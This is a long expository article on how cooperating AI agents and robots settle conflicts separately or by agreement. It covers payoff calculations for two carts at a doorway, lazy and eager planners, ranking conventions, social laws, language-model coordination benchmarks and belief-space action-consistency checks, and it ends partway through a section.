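# Separate and Agreed Conflict Resolution among Cooperating AI Agents

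## What it means to settle a conflict separately or together

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in the same surroundings, each choosing its own actions. Examples include delivery carts in a hospital and several coding assistants working on one codebase. Nwana, Lee and Jennings (1996) pointed out in *Co-ordination in software agent systems* that each agent has only local views, goals and knowledge, which may clash with those of the others even when all are willing to cooperate. Such agents can still act incoherently, for instance because they hold wrong beliefs about one another.

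Two or more agents are in conflict when they have goals or intended actions that they cannot all carry out together. They need not be hostile to each other. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition for two agents with complete information. A and B are in conflict if A would reach all its goals if B did what A asked, B would reach all its goals if A did what B asked, and nothing the two could do would achieve both sets of goals. The first two conditions exclude cases where an agent could not reach its goals even with the other's cooperation.

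Agents seldom have complete information. An agent's world model is what it takes to be true about its surroundings, the other agents and the effects of actions. Damm and colleagues represent this model as a set of states and a set of steps between them. Each state lists the statements the agent believes to be true in that state, and each step combines an action by A, an action by B and an event in the environment. An unsure agent keeps several of these models as possible worlds and looks for a strategy that works in all of them. Two agents' world models can partly overlap. For example, both carts know where the doorway is, but only one knows that the corridor behind it is blocked.

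A joint action is a combination of actions, one for each agent, that someone chooses or evaluates as a whole. "A goes and B waits" and "B goes and A waits" are both joint actions, and either may be sensible. If A carries out its part of one while B carries out its part of the other, the result is miscoordination. Both go or both wait, an outcome that neither joint action includes.

In independent resolution, each agent decides alone how to settle the conflict and acts on that decision. In consensual resolution, the agents act on one settlement that all of them have accepted, either by exchanging messages or through a rule they accepted beforehand. These labels are descriptions rather than names of schools, and researchers discuss many of the same ideas under other terms, such as tacit coordination, social law and negotiation.

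Agents can settle a conflict by agreement even if none of them sends a message at the time. In *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999) describe conflict resolution as typically a dialogue, but they also allow for a "non-verbal" kind in which agents follow a convention, such as giving right of way to the agent on the right or making the agent with the fewest commitments replan. They argue that in both cases the agents need a common mechanism for deciding what to do and in what order. They wonder, though, whether some road conventions would work in software, where the state of the world is harder to observe.

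### Facts, actions and goals

Conflicts also differ in what they are about. Damm and colleagues use the conflict triangle of the peace researcher Johan Galtung, who in 1969 described conflict in terms of inconsistent beliefs, opposing actions and incompatible goals.

Two flatmates who plan to catch the same train have a conflict over facts if one thinks it leaves at 6:10 and the other thinks it leaves at 6:40. They want the same thing, and checking the timetable resolves the conflict. Two people cooking dinner together have a conflict over actions if the roast needs the oven at 160 degrees and the bread needs it at 230. Both have their facts right and want the same dinner, but they have to settle on an order. A couple with one free week have a conflict over goals if one wants to go to the sea and the other to the mountains. More information won't help them much, and at least one of them will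 have to give something up.

Other lists classify conflicts slightly differently. The book *Conflicting Agents* lists conflicting beliefs, conflicting goals and the sharing of limited resources, which puts the conflict over the oven in a separate category. These categories can also overlap. An apparent clash of goals may rest on a mistaken belief about what the other agent sees or intends. Damm and colleagues treat these "believed" conflicts separately because agents can resolve them by exchanging information. The example that follows involves an uncertain fact and two clashing actions, but no clash of goals.

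### Two carts at a doorway

Two delivery carts, A and B, reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment, and only one can pass at a time. One cart, equally likely to be A or B, carries an urgent load. The carts share a single payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* studies coordination in a class of cooperative games where the agents also share a single payoff.

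The two workable plans are "A first" and "B first". The right plan, with the urgent cart in front, scores 10, and the wrong one scores 6. If both carts wait, the score is 0, and if both go, they collide and the score is −100. Each cart has a private signal about which load is urgent. The signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the other cart's.

Let each cart follow its own signal. Both signals are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the carts carry out the right plan. Both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the carts carry out the wrong plan, smoothly. So they agree 68% of the time. In the other 32% the signals contradict each other, and this happens in two equally likely ways. Either each cart's signal points to itself, and they collide (16%), or each cart's signal points to the other, and they stall (16%). The expected payoff is

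0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 6 + 0.16 × (−100) + 0.16 × 0 = −9.36.

If the carts ignore both signals and follow a fixed rule, "A first", the urgent cart goes first half of the time, and they score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average. If A instead sends its signal to B in one message and both carts follow it, the urgent cart goes first 80% of the time, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the carts exchange both signals, follow them when they match and use the fixed rule when they don't, the average is also 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 6 + 0.32 × 8 = 9.2.

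| How the carts decide | Same plan | Collision | Standstill | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 68% | 16% | 16% | −9.36 |
| Fixed rule, "A first" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Both follow A's signal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.2 |
| Both signals, fixed rule for ties | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.2 |

Most of the gain comes from making one shared decision. Switching from acting on separate signals to following a shared rule that ignores every signal raises the payoff by 17.36 points, and using A's signal in the shared decision adds another 1.2. Including B's signal as well adds nothing. When it matches A's, the carts do what they would have done without it, and when it contradicts A's, the two equally reliable signals cancel out and leave the odds at fifty-fifty. A third independent signal of the same quality would help, raising the payoff to about 9.58 under a majority vote,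 but this gain is small and available only to carts that already act on one decision.

These payoffs are invented, and the heavy penalty for a collision exaggerates the effect but doesn't create it. Even if a collision were no worse than a standstill, carts that follow separate signals would get only 6.64, less than the 8 they would get from a rule that doesn't depend on which load is urgent.

*GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) simulates a situation similar to this doorway. Pairs of robots approach doorways and intersections, and neither robot knows the other's errand, which might be a trip to the emergency room or to the supermarket. If both drive on at the same speed they collide, and if neither moves they deadlock. Once the robots can see each other, their language models exchange short messages, at most four per robot, about whose errand is more urgent. The robot with the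 more urgent errand keeps its speed, and the other slows down just enough to arrive as the gap clears. If they don't agree within the message limit, a preset strategy assigns the roles. The dialogue raised the share of runs in which the more urgent robot reached its goal first from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. With the carts' payoffs, that would be a rise from 8 to 10. The messages help more here than in the cart example because each robot knows its own errand for certain, while a cart has only a noisy reading.

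### When separate reasoning must agree

Two carts can be sure to act on the same plan without exchanging messages. Suppose each cart works out the joint action for both of them and then performs its own half. The halves must fit if both carts start from the same inputs, apply the same deterministic rule (one that always gives the same answer for the same inputs), and break ties between equally good answers in the same way. If the inputs are misleading, the plan can be wrong, but both carts will still follow it, and they will lose 4 points rather than the 110 they would lose in a collision.

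The first row of the table shows what happens when agents share a rule but not the same inputs. Both carts apply the rule "the cart that the signal points to goes first", but they miscoordinate 32% of the time because they apply it to different signals. A language model's inputs also include the wording of the problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a small signalling game and changed only its description, either by renaming "light on" and "light off" as red and blue lights or by translating the whole text into German. Several models changed their play even though the payoffs stayed the same. Two agents that read the same website in different languages may therefore fail the condition of having the same inputs, even if they know the same things.

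Agents can also be given the same inputs without exchanging messages. Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, found that without communication the agents' beliefs diverge and coordination collapses. They had every agent watch the same outside actor, whose reactions reflect what the team is doing, and trained a network to reconstruct the whole team's state from that actor's behaviour. The agents' beliefs then stayed consistent without communication, even in teams of sixty. An ordinary workplace may not have an actor whose behaviour reveals so much about the team.

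The carts can also fail to coordinate when they have identical inputs but use different rules. Suppose both know for certain that B's load is urgent. A follows "urgent cart first" and B follows "A first", so both wait. If they swapped rules, both would go and they would collide. Either rule would have got them through the door if both carts had used it.

A rule that both share but that involves chance fails as well, unless they share the chance. If each cart tosses its own coin to decide whether to go, they collide a quarter of the time and stall a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of −21. Weighting the coins differently cannot get the carts through the door more often. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general ceiling: if N agents choose independently from the same probability distribution over K options, the chance that they all choose different ones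 is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two carts that can each go or wait, that is one half. A single coin that both carts can see removes the problem, because its result is another input they share.

That leaves the tie-break. The carts have exchanged their signals, the signals contradict each other, and the rule has nothing more to offer. If each cart is programmed with "when in doubt, I go first", they collide in every one of these cases, and the expected payoff drops to −25.36, far worse than if they had never compared signals. With "when in doubt, after you" they stall every time and earn 6.64. Both programs contain the same sentence, but "I" picks out a different cart in each, so the sentence selects two different joint actions. A tie-break has to name a cart, or a side of the door, or something else that means the same to both. (Planners that share every fact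 run into the same difficulty when two plans are equally good.)

Even giving agents different names is not enough to resolve a conflict if no rule links each name to a choice. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of one language model collect eight balls from a table, where a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. With the models' randomness switched off, the copies completed no episodes. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not determine which balls each should take. After each collision, both copies revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

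### The case for deciding alone

Agents have good reasons not to seek agreement every time, and the most obvious is speed. An agent that decides alone can act as soon as it has its own answer, and Wagner and colleagues expect agents in time-sensitive settings to break off some conversations because the overhead of coordinating is too high. In the doorway example, A's message is worth 1.2 points, the difference between 8 and 9.2. If waiting for it delays the urgent load enough to lose more than 1.2 points, the carts do better with the fixed rule and no message.

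Privacy is another reason. Damm and colleagues propose a procedure for settling conflicts in which agents disclose first their observations, then their plans, and then their goals, so each step requires more cooperation and leaves them less privacy. This loss of privacy may not matter between two cars from the same fleet, but it might matter to car owners who have never met, and it would certainly matter to a company whose agents deal with a competitor's agents.

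Yuan and colleagues note that communication in teams of robots or vehicles can be costly, unreliable or forbidden by policy. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, have robot exploration in mind, where the channel may be missing when a decision is due. If the channel fails, an agent that waits for a reply may stop working, while one that can act without a channel continues. Even when the channel works, an agent that receives a message may not know whether the sender knows it arrived.

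A rule accepted beforehand has most of these advantages too. The rule "A first" is instant, discloses nothing and needs no channel. But somebody must have set the rule for both carts on an earlier occasion, and agents from different makers may never have had one. Independent resolution also becomes reasonable if the private signals are accurate enough. In the doorway, they would have to be right about 98.3% of the time before carts that each follow their own signal did better than the fixed rule. Even at that level, one message carrying A's signal would do better than either. The case for deciding alone is strongest when one option is tolerable whatever the other agent does. The doorway has no such option, because a cart that waits may wait forever.

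### Allowing for the other agent's reasoning

Someone might object that the carts in the example are stupid, and that a smarter cart would predict what the other cart was about to do and allow for it, rather than just reading its own signal and driving.

Suppose A plans on the assumption that B follows its own signal. Even when A's signal points to A, there is a 32% chance that B's signal points to B, in which case B will go. The risk of losing 100 points outweighs anything A can gain by moving, so A's best policy is always to wait. B then goes through half of the time, which is usually the right choice, and both carts stand still the other half. The expected payoff is 4.6, which is much better than −9.36 but less than the 8 from a simple rule.

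But B may reason about A just as A reasoned about B, in which case both carts wait every time and earn nothing. If A goes one step further and foresees that B will always wait, A's best policy is to go, but if B has taken the same step, they collide every time. If both take one more step, both wait again. Each step is correct given its assumption about the other cart, but that assumption is wrong because each cart expects the other to reason one step less than it actually does.

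An agent can do better by allowing for the other's reasoning, as the objection holds, but only if it has an accurate model of the other agent. Nwana and colleagues, citing earlier work, accepted that agents can coordinate without communicating if they have models of each other's behaviour. Such models take considerable computation. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), three robots explore an area without exchanging messages. Each robot tracks a set of hypotheses about where the others are and how they will behave, updates them as it observes more, and searches through possible behaviours for the one that best fits those hypotheses.

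An agent that faces a copy of itself seems to already have a model of its counterpart. Sinishaw and colleagues tested this with thirteen language models in single-round games without messages, telling each model that its counterparts were running the same model. They scored the results against a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Identical reasoning tended to help when the players had to make the same choice. It often hurt when they had to make different choices, since there was nothing to break the tie, and several of the smaller models landed closer to the worst possible outcome than to the equilibrium. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. This supports the objection, but it does not show that the carts could do the same at the doorway, because both players in these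 games saw the same table of payoffs, while the carts hold different readings of the world.

Yuan and colleagues measured how accurately two copies predicted each other's choices. When the copies had to pick the same object, their predictions were more than 90% accurate, but they also succeeded at this task without predicting anything. When they had to divide the objects, prediction accuracy fell to about 30%.

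People often coordinate without speaking by settling on a focal point, the option that stands out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that different language models find different options salient and so fail to coordinate, although each is competent by itself. Hayler and colleagues observed this in two models. In their game, one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for the other player, Bob, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 to remove the wall between them and let Bob see for himself. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that the meaning of the light was arbitrary and then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called that the "natural convention".

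Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy led to worse results. Without this hint, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. With it, GPT-5.2 did so in about 5% and otherwise always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. More reasoning did not reliably help. It made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to take the safe option, but it was associated with worse coordination in some smaller models, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When the instructions gave all the models the same short text of general principles for coordinating, in effect a rule accepted beforehand, they consistently removed the wall and took the certain 5.

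## Two planners who know the same facts but choose different plans

The carts at the doorway went wrong because each had its own reading of which load was urgent. Two agents can also fail when both see everything, want the same result and plan correctly. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues studied this problem in *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (2016) and in a revised version with the same title (2018). In their approach, which they call implicit coordination, the agents share a goal and each one works out a plan for the whole group, but they never negotiate or commit to a common plan. The 2018 version is motivated by robots that work alongside people, who would find it a nuisance to spell out every step.

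### Two ways past each other

The example is a grid of four cells. Cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, and cell 4 lies below cell 2. A square robot, S, starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 3. A round robot, C, starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2. Each move takes a robot into an empty neighbouring cell. The robots share the goal that both reach their destinations.

C and S can't pass each other in the row, so one of them has to step aside into cell 4. The 2016 paper describes the plan in which C steps aside. *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) also describes the plan in which S steps aside.

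| Move | C steps aside | S steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: 3 to 2 | S: 1 to 2 |
| 2 | C: 2 to 4 | S: 2 to 4 |
| 3 | S: 1 to 2 | C: 3 to 2 |
| 4 | S: 2 to 3 | C: 2 to 1 |
| 5 | C: 4 to 2 | S: 4 to 2 |
| 6 | | S: 2 to 3 |
| 7 | | C: 1 to 2 |

Any other plan that works returns the robots to a position they have already been in. Two robots fit on four cells in twelve ways, and each of these positions allows exactly two moves, so the twelve positions form a ring. From the start, the goal is five moves away in one direction and seven in the other.

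If both robots pick the same plan, they reach their goals. But a robot that only checks whether a plan reaches the goal could pick either plan, and Nebel and colleagues remark that it would be a coincidence if all the agents came up with the same one.

### Planning from the other robot's perspective

Each plan contains moves that the planner can't make itself. If C intends to step aside and let S through, it has to check that S will be able to work out, when its turn comes, that moving is a good idea. To do this, C takes the situation it expects at that point and adds every other situation that S couldn't tell apart from it, a step Bolander and colleagues call a perspective shift. The rest of the plan then has to work in all of these situations. On the grid, the shift adds no situations because S sees what C sees. Once C is in cell 4, S can see that the way to cell 3 is clear.

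*Better Eager Than Lazy?* builds on *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), which proves that after each step of such a plan, either the agents have reached the goal or at least one of them can find, from its own point of view, a plan of the same kind that includes an action for itself. But that agent may also find a plan in which another agent acts next, and the theorem doesn't determine which plan it will follow.

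### Lazy robots wait for each other

A lazy agent, as Bolander and colleagues define it, prefers plans in which someone else acts. It acts only when every plan that works requires it to.

If robots S and C are both lazy, each adopts the plan in which the other steps aside, because in that plan the other makes the first move. Each then waits for the other, and they stay in cells 1 and 3 forever. Both plans are correct, and neither robot has a reason to replan, since nothing has happened that its plan did not allow for.

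This is a deadlock. The agents have not reached the goal and at least one of them knows how they could, but none has a plan that calls for it to act now. Bolander and colleagues distinguish a deadlock from a dead end, where no agent has a plan that prescribes any action, even for another agent.

### Eager robots undo each other's moves

An eager agent acts whenever some working plan allows it to. Two eager agents cannot deadlock. If S is waiting for C, S has a working plan in which C acts next. C knows the same facts, so it can also find a working plan that starts with its own move, and because it is eager, it will act on such a plan.

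On the grid, eager C and eager S each plan to step aside, and both want to enter cell 2 first. Bolander and colleagues assume that moves happen one at a time. If C is quicker, S gives up its plan, replans from the new position and can follow C's. If S is quicker, C can adapt to S, and they arrive two moves later. Nebel and colleagues compare this to a real-time board game, where whoever acts fastest makes the move. The assumption that moves happen one at a time matters because, if the robots could move at the same instant, they would both drive into cell 2. Nebel and colleagues leave a realistic model of parallel movement as an open problem.

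Even when agents move one at a time, eager agents can keep undoing each other's moves. Bolander and colleagues give the example of a chess piece in the middle of a row of five cells. The goal is to get the piece to either end, but agent 1 can only push it left and agent 2 can only push it right. Agent 1 pushes it from cell 3 to cell 2, agent 2 pushes it back, and this repeats forever. Each push is the first step of a plan that would succeed if the other agent kept still or helped.

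Robots can get into the same loop while planning for each other's moves. Nebel and colleagues put S and C on opposite sides of a ring of eight cells and have them swap places. S plans to go round clockwise and takes a step. C had planned to go counter-clockwise, so it replans and steps counter-clockwise, expecting S to back out of the way. S then replans to go counter-clockwise and steps back to where it began. C replans to go clockwise and steps back too. They can repeat these four moves forever, although none of their individual plans visits the same position twice.

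### Which agents are sure to succeed

The remedy is to make agents optimally eager, which means that each considers only plans with the fewest remaining moves and, among those, prefers one in which it acts next. Once agent 1 has pushed the chess piece to cell 2, the left end is one move away and the right end is three, so agent 2 leaves the piece alone. On the ring, after S's first clockwise step, seven moves remain if both continue clockwise and nine if they turn round, so C also goes clockwise. On the four-cell grid, the five-move plan is the only shortest one, so S waits for C even though it is eager.

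Bolander and colleagues prove that a group of optimally eager agents always reaches the goal if the task has a solution and the agents have uniform observability. Uniform observability means that all the agents can tell apart exactly the same situations, at the start and after every action, though they don't have to know everything. Each agent also needs a policy (a plan that covers different possible situations) for every solvable situation that any agent's move might lead to.

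The proof uses the number of moves left in a shortest plan, which agents with the same information agree on. Whoever acts follows a shortest plan and lowers this number by at least one, and the others agree on the new number. Because the agents are eager, someone always acts, so the number eventually reaches zero. If the agents observe different things, they may disagree about the number, and no choice of agent types guarantees success in every solvable task.

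Finding a shortest plan for robots moving on a graph is NP-hard, so in practice computing time can grow explosively with the number of robots, and they may have to solve the problem again after every move. Nebel and colleagues propose a less computationally demanding alternative called a conservative eager agent. When it replans, it starts from the original position, treats all the moves made so far as the beginning of its new plan, and never allows a position to repeat. Since there are only finitely many positions, the robots must eventually reach their destinations, and they never need to look for a shortest plan.

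Eager robots may take a very long time to reach their destinations. Nebel and colleagues imagine n robots on separate tracks, each one step from its destination, so that n moves would be enough. Eager robots keep stepping back and forth as long as any robot is out of place, and in the worst case they go through all 2ⁿ positions. Eleven robots could therefore make 2,047 moves when eleven would do. Nebel and colleagues take these delays as an argument for communicating about plans before any robot moves. I would add that the guarantee of success still depends on moves happening one at a time, which a designer of real robots can't take for granted.

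### A shared ordering

Two lazy robots deadlock on the grid, but if one robot is eager, it goes first and they avoid the deadlock. The robots need a difference between them that both can rely on, and a designer can supply it directly.

Boutilier posed the problem for agents that act at the same time. In a multiagent Markov decision process, every agent chooses an action at each step. Their joint action determines the next situation, possibly with some randomness, and they all receive the same payoff. Each agent can work out which joint actions are best. If there is only one, each agent does its part. A coordination problem arises when several joint actions are tied for best and combining parts of different ones gives a worse result.

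The ring of eight cells has this structure if both robots move at once. They swap places in four steps if both go clockwise or both go counter-clockwise. If S goes clockwise and C counter-clockwise, they collide after two steps. As with the carts, choosing directions by separate coin tosses would fail half of the time.

Boutilier's solution is a convention based on two rankings that everyone knows in advance, one of the agents and one of the actions available to each agent. It works as follows:

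1. Every agent lists the best joint actions.
2. It keeps those in which the top-ranked agent takes its highest-ranked action among the ones that appear in the list.
3. It does the same for the next agent, and continues until one joint action is left.

If the convention ranks S above C and clockwise above counter-clockwise, both robots arrive at "both clockwise" without exchanging messages. The agents can apply the convention to each situation as it comes up, so nobody has to plan the whole course of events beforehand.

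The same idea removes the deadlock on the four-cell grid. Suppose the robots don't mind how long the trip takes, so both plans count as equally good. If C is ranked above S and moving above waiting, both robots adopt the only plan in which C moves at the outset. C goes to cell 2 and then to cell 4, S goes through cell 2 to cell 3, and C returns to cell 2. Both robots are lazy, but their preference for letting others act no longer affects the choice.

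Ranking S above C would also prevent the deadlock, but it would select the seven-move plan. The robots can avoid this by discarding the longer plan first and using the ranking only to break any remaining ties, as Boutilier does.

Unsettled ties also make it hard to plan ahead. The starting position on the ring is worth much more to robots that have a convention than to robots that toss coins. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* therefore treats the state of the coordination mechanism as part of the situation when computing the situation's value. A planner that does this can see when a slightly longer route is better because it avoids a tie that the agents have no way to break.

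### Social laws

A ranking picks out one joint action, but a designer can also forbid some actions and leave the rest to the agents. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) calls such a set of prohibitions a social law. Each prohibition pairs an action with the condition under which an agent may not take it. On the grid, it is enough to forbid S from entering cell 2 while C is in cell 3. This cuts the ring of twelve positions at the start, leaving only the five-move plan, so even a lazy C has to move.

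Shoham and Tennenholtz were thinking of a project at Stanford to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter between the robots, and if the robots had to resolve each one as it happened, they might be negotiating at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation, and each programmer can still choose their robot's route.

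Familiar traffic rules don't always work for robots, though. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple versions of "give way to the robot on your right" quickly lead to deadlocks. If four robots reach a crossing from four sides, each has another on its right, so they all wait.

Their first traffic law is safe but can be wasteful. It is for robots that can't sense each other on a square grid with n cells along each side. All robots must keep moving along one fixed, snaking loop that passes through every cell. They never collide, and each reaches its target within about n² steps. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot whose target is the cell directly behind it has to make 99 moves to get there.

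The second law assumes that robots can detect others one cell away. A coarser network of one-way rows and columns is laid over the grid, and robots pass through its junctions in order of arrival, with ties going to the robot travelling along a column. More complicated rules govern movement inside the blocks. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes roughly t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes about 3n, which is a large improvement on n² for a big grid. The gain comes from better sensors, because robots need to detect their neighbours to give way to them.

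A stricter social law lets each planner rely on more of what the others will do, but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. Finding a law under which every agent can always reach its goals is NP-complete in general, although a designer has to do it only once if the system doesn't change. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for laws that let agents reach their goals with as few constraints as possible, so that an agent whose abilities or objectives change can adapt without getting in the others' way.

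### Testing a built-in rule on language models

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. All five agents in a run were copies of one model, and they acted at the same time without exchanging messages. GPT-5.2 failed in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, either because the agents deadlocked or because time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. Agents that chose at random failed in 13%.

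The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a rule in its instructions: agents with even numbers reach for the right fork first, and agents with odd numbers reach for the left. Neighbours often start by reaching for the same fork, so one of them gets no fork and the agents can't all end up holding one each. None of the twenty runs failed. One round of messages before each action had hardly any effect (87% of runs failed), but three rounds also eliminated failures.

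Taking turns, which Bolander and colleagues assume, was enough for most of the models but not all. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs because it was in effect a lazy agent, choosing to wait so often that time ran out. The models are from 2025 and the samples are small, so the ranking of models means little, but the drop from 90% to zero is far too large to be chance.

### When the rule is not shared

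All five copies of Gemini had the same rule because the same people wrote their instructions. Agents from different makers may have different rules, and then the robots on the grid fail as the carts did when their rules differed. Both robots wait if each team ranks the other's robot first. If each team ranks its own robot first, both head for cell 2, and they avoid a collision only because robots are assumed to move one at a time.

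Makers who have never spoken can't rely on a focal point either. People often settle on the option that is unique, central or extreme, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* points out that guaranteeing a single focal point takes strong assumptions, including a shared way of breaking ties. A common standard is more dependable. The one for aircraft, for example, gives each aircraft a unique address that another can compare with its own.

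Some agents may not want to follow a rule even when all of them know it. Tennenholtz (1998), in *stable social laws*, notes that the theory assumes agents will obey the designer's law, and that some laws may look irrational once each agent has its own designer. On the grid, C makes three moves in either plan, while S makes two if C steps aside and four if S steps aside. If the law makes S step aside and S's owner pays for the battery, that owner has a reason to ignore the law, and C's owner has no particular reason to insist on it.

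## Two robots that have observed different things

The robots on the four-cell grid always saw the same position, so a shared ranking was enough to make them pick the same plan. But robots that explore a building separately see different rooms, and sending each other every image is rarely practical. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) studies what two such robots can agree on. They have the same reward function, but each has observations that the other lacks. Most earlier methods for planning in robot teams assume that all the robots have the same information when they plan, which in practice means sending each other all their observations.

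### Beliefs, histories and joint actions

A robot's history consists of the actions both robots have taken, its own observations and any observations the other robot has sent it. Its belief, b, gives the probability of each possible state of the world given that history. The common history is the part that both robots have. Observations that a robot has not sent are private.

Each robot rates a joint action a by the objective

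J(b, a) = the total reward that a robot with belief b expects if both robots carry out a.

The joint action a can cover several moves, and the expectation accounts for what the robots might observe along the way. Each robot selects the joint action with the highest J and breaks ties by a rule that both know. Because J depends on b, two robots with the same reward function can select different joint actions. They need to agree only on which joint action ranks first, not on the values of J. Kundu and colleagues call this agreement action consistency.

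The carts at the doorway lacked it whenever their signals contradicted each other. If each cart receives a signal pointing to itself, A values "A goes, B waits" at 9.2 and "A waits, B goes" at 6.8, and B's values are reversed. Each cart does its part of the joint action it prefers, so both go, which both value at −100.

### Checking for agreement without a message

VERIFYAC is a procedure that lets a robot find out, without sending anything, whether the other robot is bound to select the same joint action. From A's side it has three steps:

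1. A finds the best joint action for its own belief.
2. A goes through every observation B might have made since they last shared data. For each one, A works out what B would believe and which joint action B would then select. A has to leave its own private observations out of this calculation, because B doesn't have them.
3. A goes through every observation that A itself might have made, as far as B can tell, and works out which joint action A would have selected in each case.

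The check passes if the same joint action is best every time. The third step is necessary because only A knows what it observed. If some of A's possible observations would have led it to a different joint action, B can't be sure what A will do.

For a worked example, suppose both carts know that A has the urgent load in 90% of encounters. In the first case, both signals are right 80% of the time. In the second, B has a better sensor that is right 95% of the time. If an 80% signal points to B, the chance that A's load is the urgent one falls from 90% to

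(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

"A first" is then worth 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 6, or about 8.77. The other values follow in the same way.

| Case | Step | Possible signal | J("A first") | J("B first") | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 2 | B's signal points to A | 9.89 | 6.11 | A first |
| Both 80% | 2 | B's signal points to B | 8.77 | 7.23 | A first |
| Both 80% | 3 | A's signal points to A | 9.89 | 6.11 | A first |
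| Both 80% | 3 | A's signal points to B | 8.77 | 7.23 | A first |
| B's is 95% | 2 | B's signal points to A | 9.98 | 6.02 | A first |
| B's is 95% | 2 | B's signal points to B | 7.29 | 8.71 | **B first** |
| B's is 95% | 3 | A's signal points to A | 9.89 | 6.11 | A first |
| B's is 95% | 3 | A's signal points to B | 8.77 | 7.23 | A first |

Step 1 repeats the row of step 3 that matches the signal A actually received. The check passes with two 80% signals, and A can drive on, knowing that B will wait. It fails with the better sensor, because B would decide differently if its signal pointed to B.

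### When private information can influence the choice

Steps 2 and 3 use the common history, the lists of possible observations and the accuracy of the sensors, but not the signal that either cart actually received. B therefore does the same two calculations as A, in the opposite order. Both carts get the same result, and each knows that the other has it. They don't need a fourth step in which A imagines B imagining A imagining B, because it would repeat a calculation they have already done.

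When the check passes, each cart would have selected the same joint action whatever its signal had been, so the signals didn't influence the choice. When a signal could have changed the choice, the check fails and the cart that has the signal must share it. Private information can therefore influence a guaranteed agreement only if it is shared. Any method that guarantees agreement without messages has the same limit, because if A's choice varied with a signal that B couldn't see, B would sometimes carry out its half of the wrong plan.

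The carts could also guarantee agreement by ignoring their signals and planning from the common history alone. If the reward depends only on the state of the world, as it does for the carts, this gives the same joint action whenever VERIFYAC passes. The value of a joint action under the common history is an average of its values over a cart's possible signals, so a joint action that is best for every signal is also best on average. The check adds the assurance that neither cart has private evidence that would, by itself, favour another plan. Kundu and colleagues contrast this with a fixed rule, which also produces agreement but may select a joint action that both robots consider poor.

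### Sending data until the check passes

If VERIFYAC fails, a second procedure, ENFORCEAC, makes the robots share observations and run the check again. A robot sends data if its own possible observations lead to different joint actions, or if the other robot's possible observations all lead to a joint action that the first robot wouldn't select. Each robot can work out who has to send, so neither needs to ask.

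In the failing example, B has to send its signal but A usually doesn't. B's signal points to A 86% of the time. When it does, "A first" is best whatever A's own signal was, so the check passes after one message. In the other 14% of cases, the chance that A's load is urgent drops to 32%. A then has to send its signal too, because if it points to A, the chance goes back up to 65%. On average the carts send 1.14 messages, compared with 2 if they always share both signals.

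The procedure must end, since in the worst case the robots send everything and plan from identical beliefs. Usually they stop earlier, when their beliefs still differ but they have agreed on a joint action that is best according to each robot's beliefs.

The longer the robots go without communicating, the more computing time they need. If an observation can take n values and the robots haven't shared anything for p steps, each has to consider nᵖ possible sequences of observations by the other. With a yes-or-no sensor, that is 32 sequences after five steps and 1,024 after ten.

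### Allowing for unlikely observations

VERIFYAC fails if even one very unlikely observation would change a robot's choice. A relaxed version, R-VERIFYAC, instead adds up the probabilities of all the observations that favour a given joint action in steps 2 and 3. The joint action passes if, in both steps, its total is either the highest or above 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε.

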